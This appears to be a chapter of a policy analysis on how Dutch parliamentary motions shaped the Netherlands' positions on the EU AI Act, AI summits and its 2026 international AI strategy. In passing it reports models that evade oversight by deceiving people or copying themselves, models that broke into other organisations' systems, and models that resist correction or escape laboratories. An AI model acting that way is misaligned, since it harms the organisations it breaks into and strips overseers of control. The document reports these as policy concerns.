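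### An explicit instruction: recommendation algorithms

Motion no. 193 shows what the House can achieve when it tells a cabinet exactly what to argue for. Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz tabled it on 6 July 2023 (*Motie van de leden Rajkowski en Dekker-Abdulaziz*, 2023). In the preamble they cite a warning from the Dutch intelligence and security services that recommendation algorithms could spread extremist ideas, disinformation and conspiracy theories in a way that encouraged radicalisation and in the long run endangered democracy. They add that, according to researchers and whistleblowers, platforms prioritised extreme content because it earned more money. In their view the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, did not offer enough ways to stop this.

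The motion asked the cabinet to commit itself at European level to "banning disruptive recommendation algorithms", for example by arguing for such measures in the AI Act talks. It also asked the cabinet to report on its steps before the debate on the digital affairs budget. The motion is more demanding than the one on AI safety research because it names a goal, a negotiation in which to pursue it and a deadline for reporting back.

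The cabinet acted within three months, but it did not ask for a ban. The European Parliament wanted to classify the recommendation algorithms of the largest platforms as high-risk AI. The Netherlands told the Spanish presidency that it was willing to support this, and gave the motion as its reason. The VVD was pleased and asked how other member states viewed the idea, but the cabinet replied that their positions were confidential.

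Under a ban, a platform would have to switch off an algorithm that counted as disruptive, while a high-risk label would let it keep using the algorithm if it assessed the risks, documented the system and arranged human oversight.

In October Bontenbal asked the cabinet for a separate letter on the motion. Van Huffelen replied on 7 November in a letter from the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations, which repeated the support for the high-risk label and added that the Digital Services Act already contained safeguards. Very large platforms had to offer at least one version of their service without recommendations based on profiling, and all platforms had to explain the main factors behind their recommendations. The state secretary therefore considered the motion dealt with.

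That was a generous reading, because Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz had written that the Digital Services Act was insufficient, and Van Huffelen relied on the same act to answer them. The trilogue was also still going on. Van Huffelen had doubts about the problem itself and cited a study for the justice ministry, which found that recommendation algorithms played a limited role in right-wing extremist radicalisation online.

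Negotiators dropped the European Parliament's proposal, and the final AI Act does not list social media recommendation algorithms among its high-risk systems. In October 2025, Buijsse and Rajkowski (2025), in *Motie van de leden Buijsse en Rajkowski*, recalled motion no. 193 and asked the government to press the European Commission about social media, this time on the basis of the Digital Services Act. They observed that platforms still seemed to benefit from showing extremist content and did not remove illegal content well enough.

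The motion is still the strongest evidence that the House influenced the Dutch position in the AI Act talks. The Council's text of December 2022 did not treat these algorithms as high-risk, and after the motion the Netherlands supported a European Parliament proposal to do so. The cabinet gave the motion as its reason. It might have supported the proposal anyway, but no other cause is as well documented. A motion asking for independent tests of frontier models before release, for example, could have changed the Dutch position in the same way, but nobody seems to have tabled one during the talks.

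### The pressure to slow the Act down

After the EU adopted the AI Act, the argument shifted from what the act should contain to whether companies could cope with it. In 2025 the House gave the cabinet conflicting instructions. In the spring it adopted a motion by Kathmann asking the Netherlands to push for European technology law to be enforced and strengthened. On 20 May it also adopted the *Motie van de leden Martens-America en Vermeer* (2025; 21 501-30, no. 645).

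Martens-America and Vermeer cited Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, who wrote in a report on Europe's competitiveness that the AI Act could "undermine" AI development in the EU. They wanted the government to lead the push for an "omnibus" for digital legislation, a single package that simplifies several laws at once, and to argue where relevant for pauses in applying the rules, with explicit attention to the AI Act. Ten parties voted for their motion, including Volt, the CDA and NSC (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Rapport van Mario Draghi over het concurrentievermogen van Europa*, 2025). D66 and GroenLinks-PvdA voted against.

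The words "where relevant" left the choice to the cabinet. On 2 September, Valize (2025) tried to remove that freedom in *Motie van het lid Valize* (21 501-33, no. 1146), asking the government to work actively in Brussels for a temporary pause in the duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems until the EU had provided clear technical and legal frameworks. Valize also asked the cabinet to report to the House before the Christmas recess.

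The request in this motion sets no length for the pause, though people often describe it as a two-year pause. The two years appear only in the preamble, as something dozens of European technology companies and other parties had called for. A pause that lasted until every term was clear could have been much shorter than two years, or longer.

This motion was important for catastrophic risk because it included general-purpose models. The duties for these models had started to apply only a month earlier. Valize did not exclude models with systemic risk from the motion, even though he argued that small businesses might have to invest twice if the Commission issued technical standards late. Hardly any small business trains a model large enough to fall under the systemic-risk rules.

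Vincent Karremans, the Minister of Economic Affairs, had asked many AI entrepreneurs what they thought of the Act. He said in the debate that most objected to its vague terms rather than to the law itself, and that stopping now would leave the terms vague (Tweede Kamer, *Formele Telecomraad d.d. 6 juni 2025*, 2025). He preferred to clarify them in Europe and to set up a desk where companies could ask whether their product complied.

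Karremans did not rule out arguing for a pause later, and said Valize had a valid point. He hesitated between advising against the motion and calling it untimely, and warned that an untimely motion might hang over the market for years. He let Valize choose, and Valize preferred "untimely".

The House rejected the motion a week later. The VVD, BBB, JA21, FVD and PVV voted in favour, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Formele Telecomraad d.d. 6 juni 2025* (2025). These five parties had won 72 of the 150 seats at the 2023 election, so the vote was close. The VVD is Karremans's own party, although he considered the motion premature. Volt, NSC, the CDA, the ChristenUnie and the SGP had voted for the softer text in May but did not support this one.

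### The simplification package

The European Commission presented its digital omnibus on 19 November 2025. Members then tried to influence the Dutch position before the Telecom Council of 5 December. Jansen, a member for the radical-right FVD, asked the minister to argue for a higher threshold for classing a system as high-risk, on the grounds that American companies did not face the duties that come with that classification (Jansen, 2025; 21 501-33, no. 1175). The House adopted a motion by Flach of the SGP and Vermeer of BBB on simplifying the EU's privacy law (Tweede Kamer). Neither request was about the most powerful models.

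The cabinet did not yet have its own position on the package. On 2 December, in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Beantwoording SO-vragen Telecomraad* (2025), it told members that it was working on its assessment at an accelerated pace. The House had asked it in May to take the lead on such a package, but the cabinet was probably not the main force behind this one, since it was still hurrying to assess the proposal two weeks after publication.

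In May 2026 the EU institutions reached a deal on the AI Act part of the package. The deal gave companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk systems. The duties on models with systemic risk remained in force, and in June Aerdts described them to the V-100 participants as existing law.

The deal therefore did part of what Valize had wanted, for high-risk systems, but not the part that mattered most for loss of control. It cannot be attributed to his motion, which the House had rejected. Motion no. 645, which asked for an omnibus and for pauses, is a more plausible influence. But by the time the House adopted that motion, the Commission had already started a series of simplification packages and aimed to cut administrative burdens by at least a quarter. European companies were lobbying for the same thing, so there would almost certainly have been a package even without the Dutch House.

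The House's rejection of the motion in September may have mattered more than anything it asked for. If about four opponents had switched sides, the House would have instructed the cabinet to argue for pausing the rules on the most capable models. The Netherlands could not have imposed a pause on the rest of the EU, but it would have reversed its own 2023 position.

### Frontier AI for Europe

In 2026 members worried more about access to American AI than about the burden of European rules. The House debated the European summit of 18 and 19 June with Prime Minister Jetten, and Klos of D66 spoke first, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Europese top d.d. 18-19 juni 2026* (2026). The American export ban that made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also dates from June.

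On 16 June 2026, Klos and Dassen tabled a motion (*Motie van de leden Klos en Dassen*, 21 501-20, no. 2405) asking the government to take the lead, with European partners, in improving the computing power, research and talent available for developing leading frontier models. They wanted to make the Netherlands and Europe more independent, and argued that the availability of AI should not depend on "unilateral decisions by third countries".

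The motion asks only for the capacity and sets no safety condition. More frontier laboratories would mean more competition between them and more places where people could lose control of a model. However, a European laboratory would fall directly under European law, and a European supervisor could inspect it. Two days after tabling the motion, Dassen published his memorandum calling for a worldwide ban on the most dangerous AI. The two proposals are consistent if the ban also applies to European companies.

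It is hard to detect a change in the Dutch position here. In September 2025 Karremans had already told the House about plans for an AI factory, a computing facility for AI, and said that Europe was "20–0" behind. He wanted other countries to depend on Europe for something too. In September 2026 the cabinet set aside €120 million for a European AI project, which fits both the motion and the earlier policy. Klos belonged to the prime minister's party, and members of a governing party often ask for things the cabinet already wants to do. The export ban would have been a strong reason to act even without the motion.

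### An emergency summit, then a plea to Costa

That summer Dassen also wanted the European Council, in which the heads of state and government meet, to hold a summit on AI. This time the cabinet refused, and Aerdts confirmed in writing on 30 June that it saw no need for one. On the same day Dassen (2026), in *Motie van het lid Dassen* (32 852, no. 419), asked the cabinet to work for an emergency summit that summer. He called its view an inaccurate reading of developments in AI. The motion is in a file on the supply of raw materials.

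On 2 July he replaced it. The preamble stayed the same, but the request in Dassen (2026), in *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Dassen* (no. 424), was easier to meet:

| | No. 419, 30 June | No. 424, 2 July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the government should do | Work for an emergency summit | Argue for an extra summit with António Costa, president of the European Council |
| When | That summer | No date |
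| Subject | AI's effects on the economy and society | Only AI's effects on the economy, security and society |
| Purpose | Discuss the effects and take action | Not specified |

Jetten could have carried out the second version with a telephone call. The change was sensible, because Costa can convene the European Council and the Netherlands cannot. Dassen also added security to the list of subjects, which left room for cyberattacks or models that escape their makers' control, though he mentioned neither. A summit entirely about jobs and chips would still have met the request.

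The printed texts of that summer's three motions do not record how the House voted, so their influence has to be judged by what the cabinet did. By early December 2026 there was no sign that European leaders had held a summit devoted to AI, or that the cabinet had dropped its view that none was needed. The cabinet paid more attention to AI that autumn, but by then OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Those incidents explain the change better than a request for a summit does.

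## Did the House change what the Netherlands says at AI summits?

The Netherlands had endorsed the closing texts of four worldwide AI summits by the time Dassen asked for a European one. The first two texts warned that people could lose control of AI, but the last two did not mention this risk. Dutch ministers seem to have followed the host countries in both cases. The House did get a written strategy for Dutch AI diplomacy, but the cabinet published it after the fourth summit and left out the aim the House had set for it.

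### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), it said it wanted to tackle the risks of AI in order to seize the benefits. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, according to a British minister in the House of Commons debate *AI Seoul Summit* (Parallel Parliament, 2024). The Netherlands was one of them. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and of unintended problems in controlling them. The Dutch government had therefore signed a warning about loss of control almost six months before Six Dijkstra tabled a motion on it.

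Britain and South Korea organised the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The ministerial statement, which the Netherlands supported, describes models that might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The countries also agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks and to have proposals ready before the next summit.

That summit, in Paris in February 2025, had a different emphasis. France called it the AI Action Summit, and its closing statement is about inclusive and sustainable AI and contains no thresholds. The Netherlands signed the statement, though the United States and Britain refused to. A year later India held an AI Impact Summit, mainly about spreading the benefits of AI.

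| Summit | Dutch representation | Loss of control or catastrophe in the closing text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Minister or state secretary | Both |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Not on the cabinet's list of summits attended by ministers | Models that evade human oversight; severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | Minister or state secretary | Neither |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Prime Minister Schoof | Neither |

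In December 2025 the cabinet gave the House a list of Dutch attendance at AI summits. The list did not name the attendees and left out the Seoul summit, possibly because only officials went there. The cabinet was still considering whether to take part in the New Delhi summit. The list appears in a passage on cooperation with the global South, and the cabinet did not report what its representatives had argued for at any of the summits.

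Before that, ministers had told the House little beyond Van Huffelen's few remarks on Bletchley in April 2024. In June 2024 the cabinet mentioned, in an answer about hallucinations (false statements that language models produce), that it had argued internationally for AI safety. It had done so, for example, at the United Nations and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, according to the Tweede Kamer record.

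Schoof, by then caretaker prime minister, attended the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. According to the government's announcement, *Prime Minister Dick Schoof Visits AI Impact Summit in India* (Netherlands and You), the Netherlands wanted to present itself as a partner for AI collaboration, with a focus on trade, investment, innovation, knowledge and talent. It also wanted more cooperation between countries that sought a "safe, responsible, and sustainable digital future". After the summit, Schoof went to Bengaluru to visit a Philips campus and meet technology start-ups.

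The Netherlands helped prepare this summit by co-chairing the working group on AI for economic growth and social good. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi thanked Schoof for this, according to the website of Modi's office (PMINDIA, 2026). A government that wanted to press the others on loss of control would more naturally have worked on security and trust, another of the summit's themes. Schoof said he was confident that the declaration would steer future policy discussions.

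The declaration gives little direction on dangerous AI. Its section on security, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), recognises "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that leave room for innovation. It also welcomes a voluntary platform for sharing tools and tests. The declaration was unlikely to restrict anyone because it had to be acceptable to all ninety countries that endorsed it, including the United States, China and Russia.

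After the first summit, at Bletchley, governments set up an expert panel that publishes reports on AI safety. The Dutch academic Haroon Sheikh has a prominent role in it. The cabinet cited the panel's 2026 report in its international strategy in July of that year. The report treats loss of control as a separate risk, but the cabinet wrote only about systems that make mistakes or "show unpredictable behaviour".

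### What the advisory council recommended

The Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) sent its advice on AI in foreign policy on 17 June 2025. It was mainly concerned with power, democracy and Europe's dependence on others, and made five recommendations:

- keep the EU's existing digital laws and make sure they work, while helping European companies to innovate;
- lead a group of European countries in building AI capacity of their own;
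- turn Dutch policy into one clear vision, at home and abroad;
- take the lead in some existing international initiatives, with attention to safety and to "eliminating the most harmful forms of AI";
- work more closely on AI with like-minded partners in the global South.

The phrase about eliminating harmful AI comes closest to motion no. 1160, in which Six Dijkstra and colleagues asked for diplomacy against disruptive autonomous systems. The cabinet could have used the motion to explain which systems it wanted to stop.

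The cabinet replied on 12 December 2025 in paper 26 643, no. 1445, published by the Tweede Kamer as *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Economische Zaken* (2025). It endorsed the council's analysis in full. It responded to the fourth recommendation by describing Dutch activities and achievements at length, including chairing a coalition for online freedom and ranking first in an index of responsible AI. Two Dutch experts, Marietje Schaake and Virginia Dignum, had also sat on the UN's advisory body on AI. The cabinet did not say which forms of AI it considered most harmful, or how anyone might eliminate them.

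In its reply, the cabinet described artificial general intelligence as a breakthrough that the United States and China each hoped to reach first. It concluded that Europe was behind and needed an ambitious strategy. It did not mention loss of control. Someone worried about that risk might have concluded from the same race that the United States and China had too little reason to be careful.

In its reply, the cabinet welcomed the decision by OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral to sign the EU's code of practice for the most advanced AI models. It saw this as a sign that European rules could set standards elsewhere. European rules are probably the most practical way for Dutch policy to affect an AI company in California, but only if the company wants to sell its model in Europe.

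### The motion and the strategy compared

The cabinet said its December letter described current policy, and left the level of ambition to be set in the international strategy it was still writing. The motion therefore has to be compared with both the letter and the finished strategy, *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie* of July 2026.

| What the motion asked for | Reply to the AIV, December 2025 | Strategy, July 2026 |
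| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI strategy to supplement the cyber strategy | In preparation | Published |
| Diplomacy | An opportunity to build on Dutch experience in cyber diplomacy | A few coalitions with like-minded countries; more knowledge of AI at embassies |
| Worldwide effect | Work through the UN, OECD and Council of Europe | The same forums, chosen more selectively |
| Countering development | Partnerships to address the risks of AI development; no system to be stopped | Agreements on "safe development"; exploring oversight of computing power |
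| Countering use | Norms on human rights and military AI | The same, with export controls against unwanted end use |
| Disruptive autonomous systems | Autonomous weapons only | Autonomous weapons; "unpredictable behaviour" as a general risk |

The cabinet produced the document and carried out some of the diplomacy the motion asked for, but it did not adopt the motion's purpose. Both papers use the motion's verb, *tegengaan* ("counter"), but apply it to other problems. In December the cabinet wanted to counter the concentration of power in a few technology companies. In July it wanted to counter both AI-driven oppression by autocratic regimes and duplication between international forums.

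The strategy's three goals are competitiveness, sovereignty, and responsible and safe use. Loss of control would fit most naturally under the third, where the cabinet plans to work with other countries against advanced cyberattacks, disinformation, foreign influence and risky military uses of AI. It also seeks agreements on safe development, access, transparency and crisis response to reduce the risk of misuse and "uncontrolled escalation". It is unclear whether the cabinet also meant AI systems that stop obeying their users, because an escalation can get out of hand even when every system involved does what its user wants.

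An agreement on safe development could require companies to test whether a model resists correction, and crisis response could cover an agent that escapes from a laboratory. The strategy allows for both measures but does not commit Dutch diplomats to ask for them.

### A subject the Netherlands chose for itself

The Netherlands acted quite differently on military AI. In February 2023 the government held the first conference on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, and in 2024 it co-hosted the second. The foreign minister also launched a two-year global commission of independent experts. Officials later joined regional consultations in Geneva, Islamabad and Nairobi, according to a letter published by the Tweede Kamer. The Netherlands initiated the first UN resolution on military AI, which a large majority adopted in 2024, and a second in 2025. It also chairs the UN expert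 group on lethal autonomous weapons from 2024 to 2026.

These talks show that the Netherlands can get a subject onto the UN agenda within two years, although they have not produced a ban and the cabinet admitted in December 2025 that some powerful countries take little notice of them. The Netherlands has not tried anything similar for loss of control over AI. Military AI was an easier choice, since governments command their own armed forces, whereas private companies build frontier models. The talks also began more than a year before motion no. 1160, so their start was not a response to it.

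### A treaty, red lines or a halt

The Dutch government does support a binding treaty on AI, but one with a different purpose from the treaty in Dassen's memorandum. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, has drawn up a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The cabinet describes it as the first legally binding international agreement on AI and wants as many countries as possible to join. The Netherlands was also among the first to test the accompanying method for assessing AI systems.

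The convention requires countries to protect people's rights and democratic institutions against present and future risks of AI. Those risks could include some of the harm done by a system nobody controls. The convention does not limit how capable a model may become or require any company to stop training one.

The Netherlands will chair the Council of Europe in 2027. On 23 April 2026, *Motie van de leden Kathmann en El Boujdaini* asked the government to explore whether AI's effects on human rights and democracy could be part of its programme as chair. Ten weeks later, the cabinet wrote in its strategy that it would use the chairmanship to get more countries to support the convention and similar rules. The motion may have encouraged this, although the cabinet was already promoting the convention in December and its strategy does not mention the motion.

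The strategy does not propose a new treaty on the most dangerous AI. It refers to *afspraken* ("agreements"), which can mean anything from a treaty to a joint statement. The cabinet also wants to judge international initiatives critically and simplify them where they overlap. This is sensible because many forums already discuss AI, but it makes it harder for a new treaty organisation to win Dutch support.

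The clearest statement on red lines remains the "no limit" answer that Aerdts gave the V-100 participants, though it seems to have been less deliberate than it sounds. Civil servants summarised the draft answers for the state secretary in a note of 10 June, the Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering's *Beantwoording vragen V-100 over AI en impact toekomstige generaties* (2026). They mentioned opportunities, risks and the need for flexible policy, but did not highlight the "no limit" sentence. They probably meant it as a description of the AI Act, not as a decision to oppose red lines.

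The answer still fits poorly with what the Netherlands had signed in Seoul. It does not contradict the agreement outright, because a threshold can trigger extra safeguards instead of a ban, but countries that agree to identify thresholds for severe risk should at least be able to say what happens when a model crosses one. Aerdts could have told the participants about the Seoul agreement and what had become of it. Members of the House do not seem to have held ministers to it either, though they could have quoted it as a Dutch commitment.

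The cabinet has not adopted a halt to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) as a Dutch aim. In the same month, Klos and Dassen were asking it to help Europe develop leading frontier models, so the cabinet was hearing different views from the House on this.

### ASML as leverage

On 13 December 2025, the day after the cabinet replied to the AIV, about 25 people protested in Amsterdam for a halt to superintelligence. PauseAI (2025), which organised the protest, chose the Netherlands because of ASML's monopoly on the machines for making the most advanced chips. It demanded that the government require ASML to supply only customers who:

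- commit themselves to a moratorium on superintelligence in a binding agreement;
- accept checks by an independent regulatory commission;
- demand the same from their own business customers.

The last condition matters most, because ASML's customers make chips and don't usually train frontier models. PauseAI wanted the obligation passed down the supply chain to the AI companies. It argued that ASML already withholds machines from China and Russia for security reasons and can shut machines down remotely. In its view, medical research and other useful AI could continue.

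A general condition for every ASML customer would be a large departure from Dutch export policy. In answers from May 2026, published by the Tweede Kamer, the cabinet explained that the legal framework is an EU regulation on goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials judge each licence application on its merits, without singling out countries in advance, and national security is decisive. The cabinet added that export control "is not an export ban".

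A government that regarded uncontrollable AI as a serious threat to the Netherlands could argue for such a condition on national security grounds, since making chips for that AI could count as an unwanted end use of the machine. But in 2024 the Dutch security services described the chance of AI taking control and affecting national security as "very small". As long as that remains the official assessment, a minister would find it hard to justify refusing a licence on those grounds.

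The Netherlands would also face a diplomatic obstacle if it used ASML to impose conditions on AI laboratories in California. The cabinet has been resisting the MATCH Act, an American bill that would affect exports by foreign companies such as ASML. It told members of Congress and the American government that it objected to rules that reach beyond a country's borders, according to the Tweede Kamer. It maintained that each country is responsible for its own export law. The Netherlands would be regulating its own exports, but the American government might well see the conditions as the same kind of overreach.

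China accounted for 33 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2025, and members of the House asked how the American bill would affect the company, its suppliers and jobs. The cabinet warned that such broad measures could significantly affect chip companies' revenue. PauseAI's conditions would apply to buyers everywhere, so the possible loss would be larger.

The government regards the Dutch chip industry as leverage. It writes in its strategy that the industry's indispensable role brings "economic and diplomatic advantages", and it wants to use this position to strengthen Dutch and European sovereignty. It does not propose to make safety commitments a condition of sale. The closest it comes is a plan to explore "compute governance" (rules and oversight for powerful AI computing facilities) with like-minded countries to limit misuse and escalation.

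This plan leaves more room than the licensing policy does, because talks about oversight of computing power could eventually lead to the kind of chip register that Dassen wants. The Netherlands would contribute ASML's expertise to those talks. But the plan is still exploratory, and the strategy gives no date, budget or list of partners for it. PauseAI demanded a condition on sales, while the cabinet has so far offered only to look into oversight, and its reasons differ from PauseAI's.

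### House, allies or events?

The House does not seem to have adopted a motion telling ministers what to say at any of the four summits. The choices of allies and host countries explain Dutch conduct best. The Netherlands signed warnings about control of AI when Britain put safety first, and endorsed a text about AI's benefits when India emphasized those. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) announced that the EU had also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so a Dutch refusal would have been more remarkable than the signature.

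The House's influence on the strategy is much clearer, since the cabinet wrote it to carry out motion no. 1160. According to Berendsen and colleagues, the strategy also fulfilled a promise made to Senator Van Rooijen on 4 November 2025. The motion was almost eighteen months old by then, so the Senate may have helped to get the strategy finished. Without parliament, the cabinet might still have written a strategy in response to the AIV's advice, but it had promised this one before the AIV gave that advice.

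Parliament had less influence on the content of the July strategy. Securing access to the most advanced AI models is a priority in the strategy but was not one in the December reply. On 12 June, Anthropic had cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the American export decision. The cabinet was presumably well into drafting by then, so the cutoff may only have strengthened an existing passage.

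On 31 August, Aerdts (2026), in *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*, confirmed that Europe had no model of comparable quality, so the Netherlands needed to work with EU partners and middle powers to secure access. Aerdts also reported that the Netherlands had expressed conditional interest in a Franco-German project to develop frontier AI. Here an event clearly influenced policy, pushing the cabinet towards more frontier AI in Europe rather than towards limits on it.

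In December 2025 the cabinet had already named four middle powers, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Japan, as possible partners for building AI capacity. Dassen's memorandum appeared six months later, so the cabinet cannot have taken the idea from it.

The testing plans have more mixed origins. In July the cabinet announced that it would seek to join an international network for evaluating advanced AI and was exploring a Dutch safety institute. Neither plan is in the December reply. The study of an institute dates from the cabinet's 1 June answers to members' questions about Mythos, a powerful new model, so the questions and the model both played a part, as did the British example. Of the measures in the strategy, testing could do most about loss of control, because it could show Dutch ministers what a model does when somebody tries to stop it.

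The cabinet has promised to send parliament a written progress report on the strategy every two years, reviewing its goals in light of new technology and international developments. The first would be due in mid-2028, after the Dutch chairmanship of the Council of Europe and shortly before the Netherlands takes over the EU presidency in 2029.
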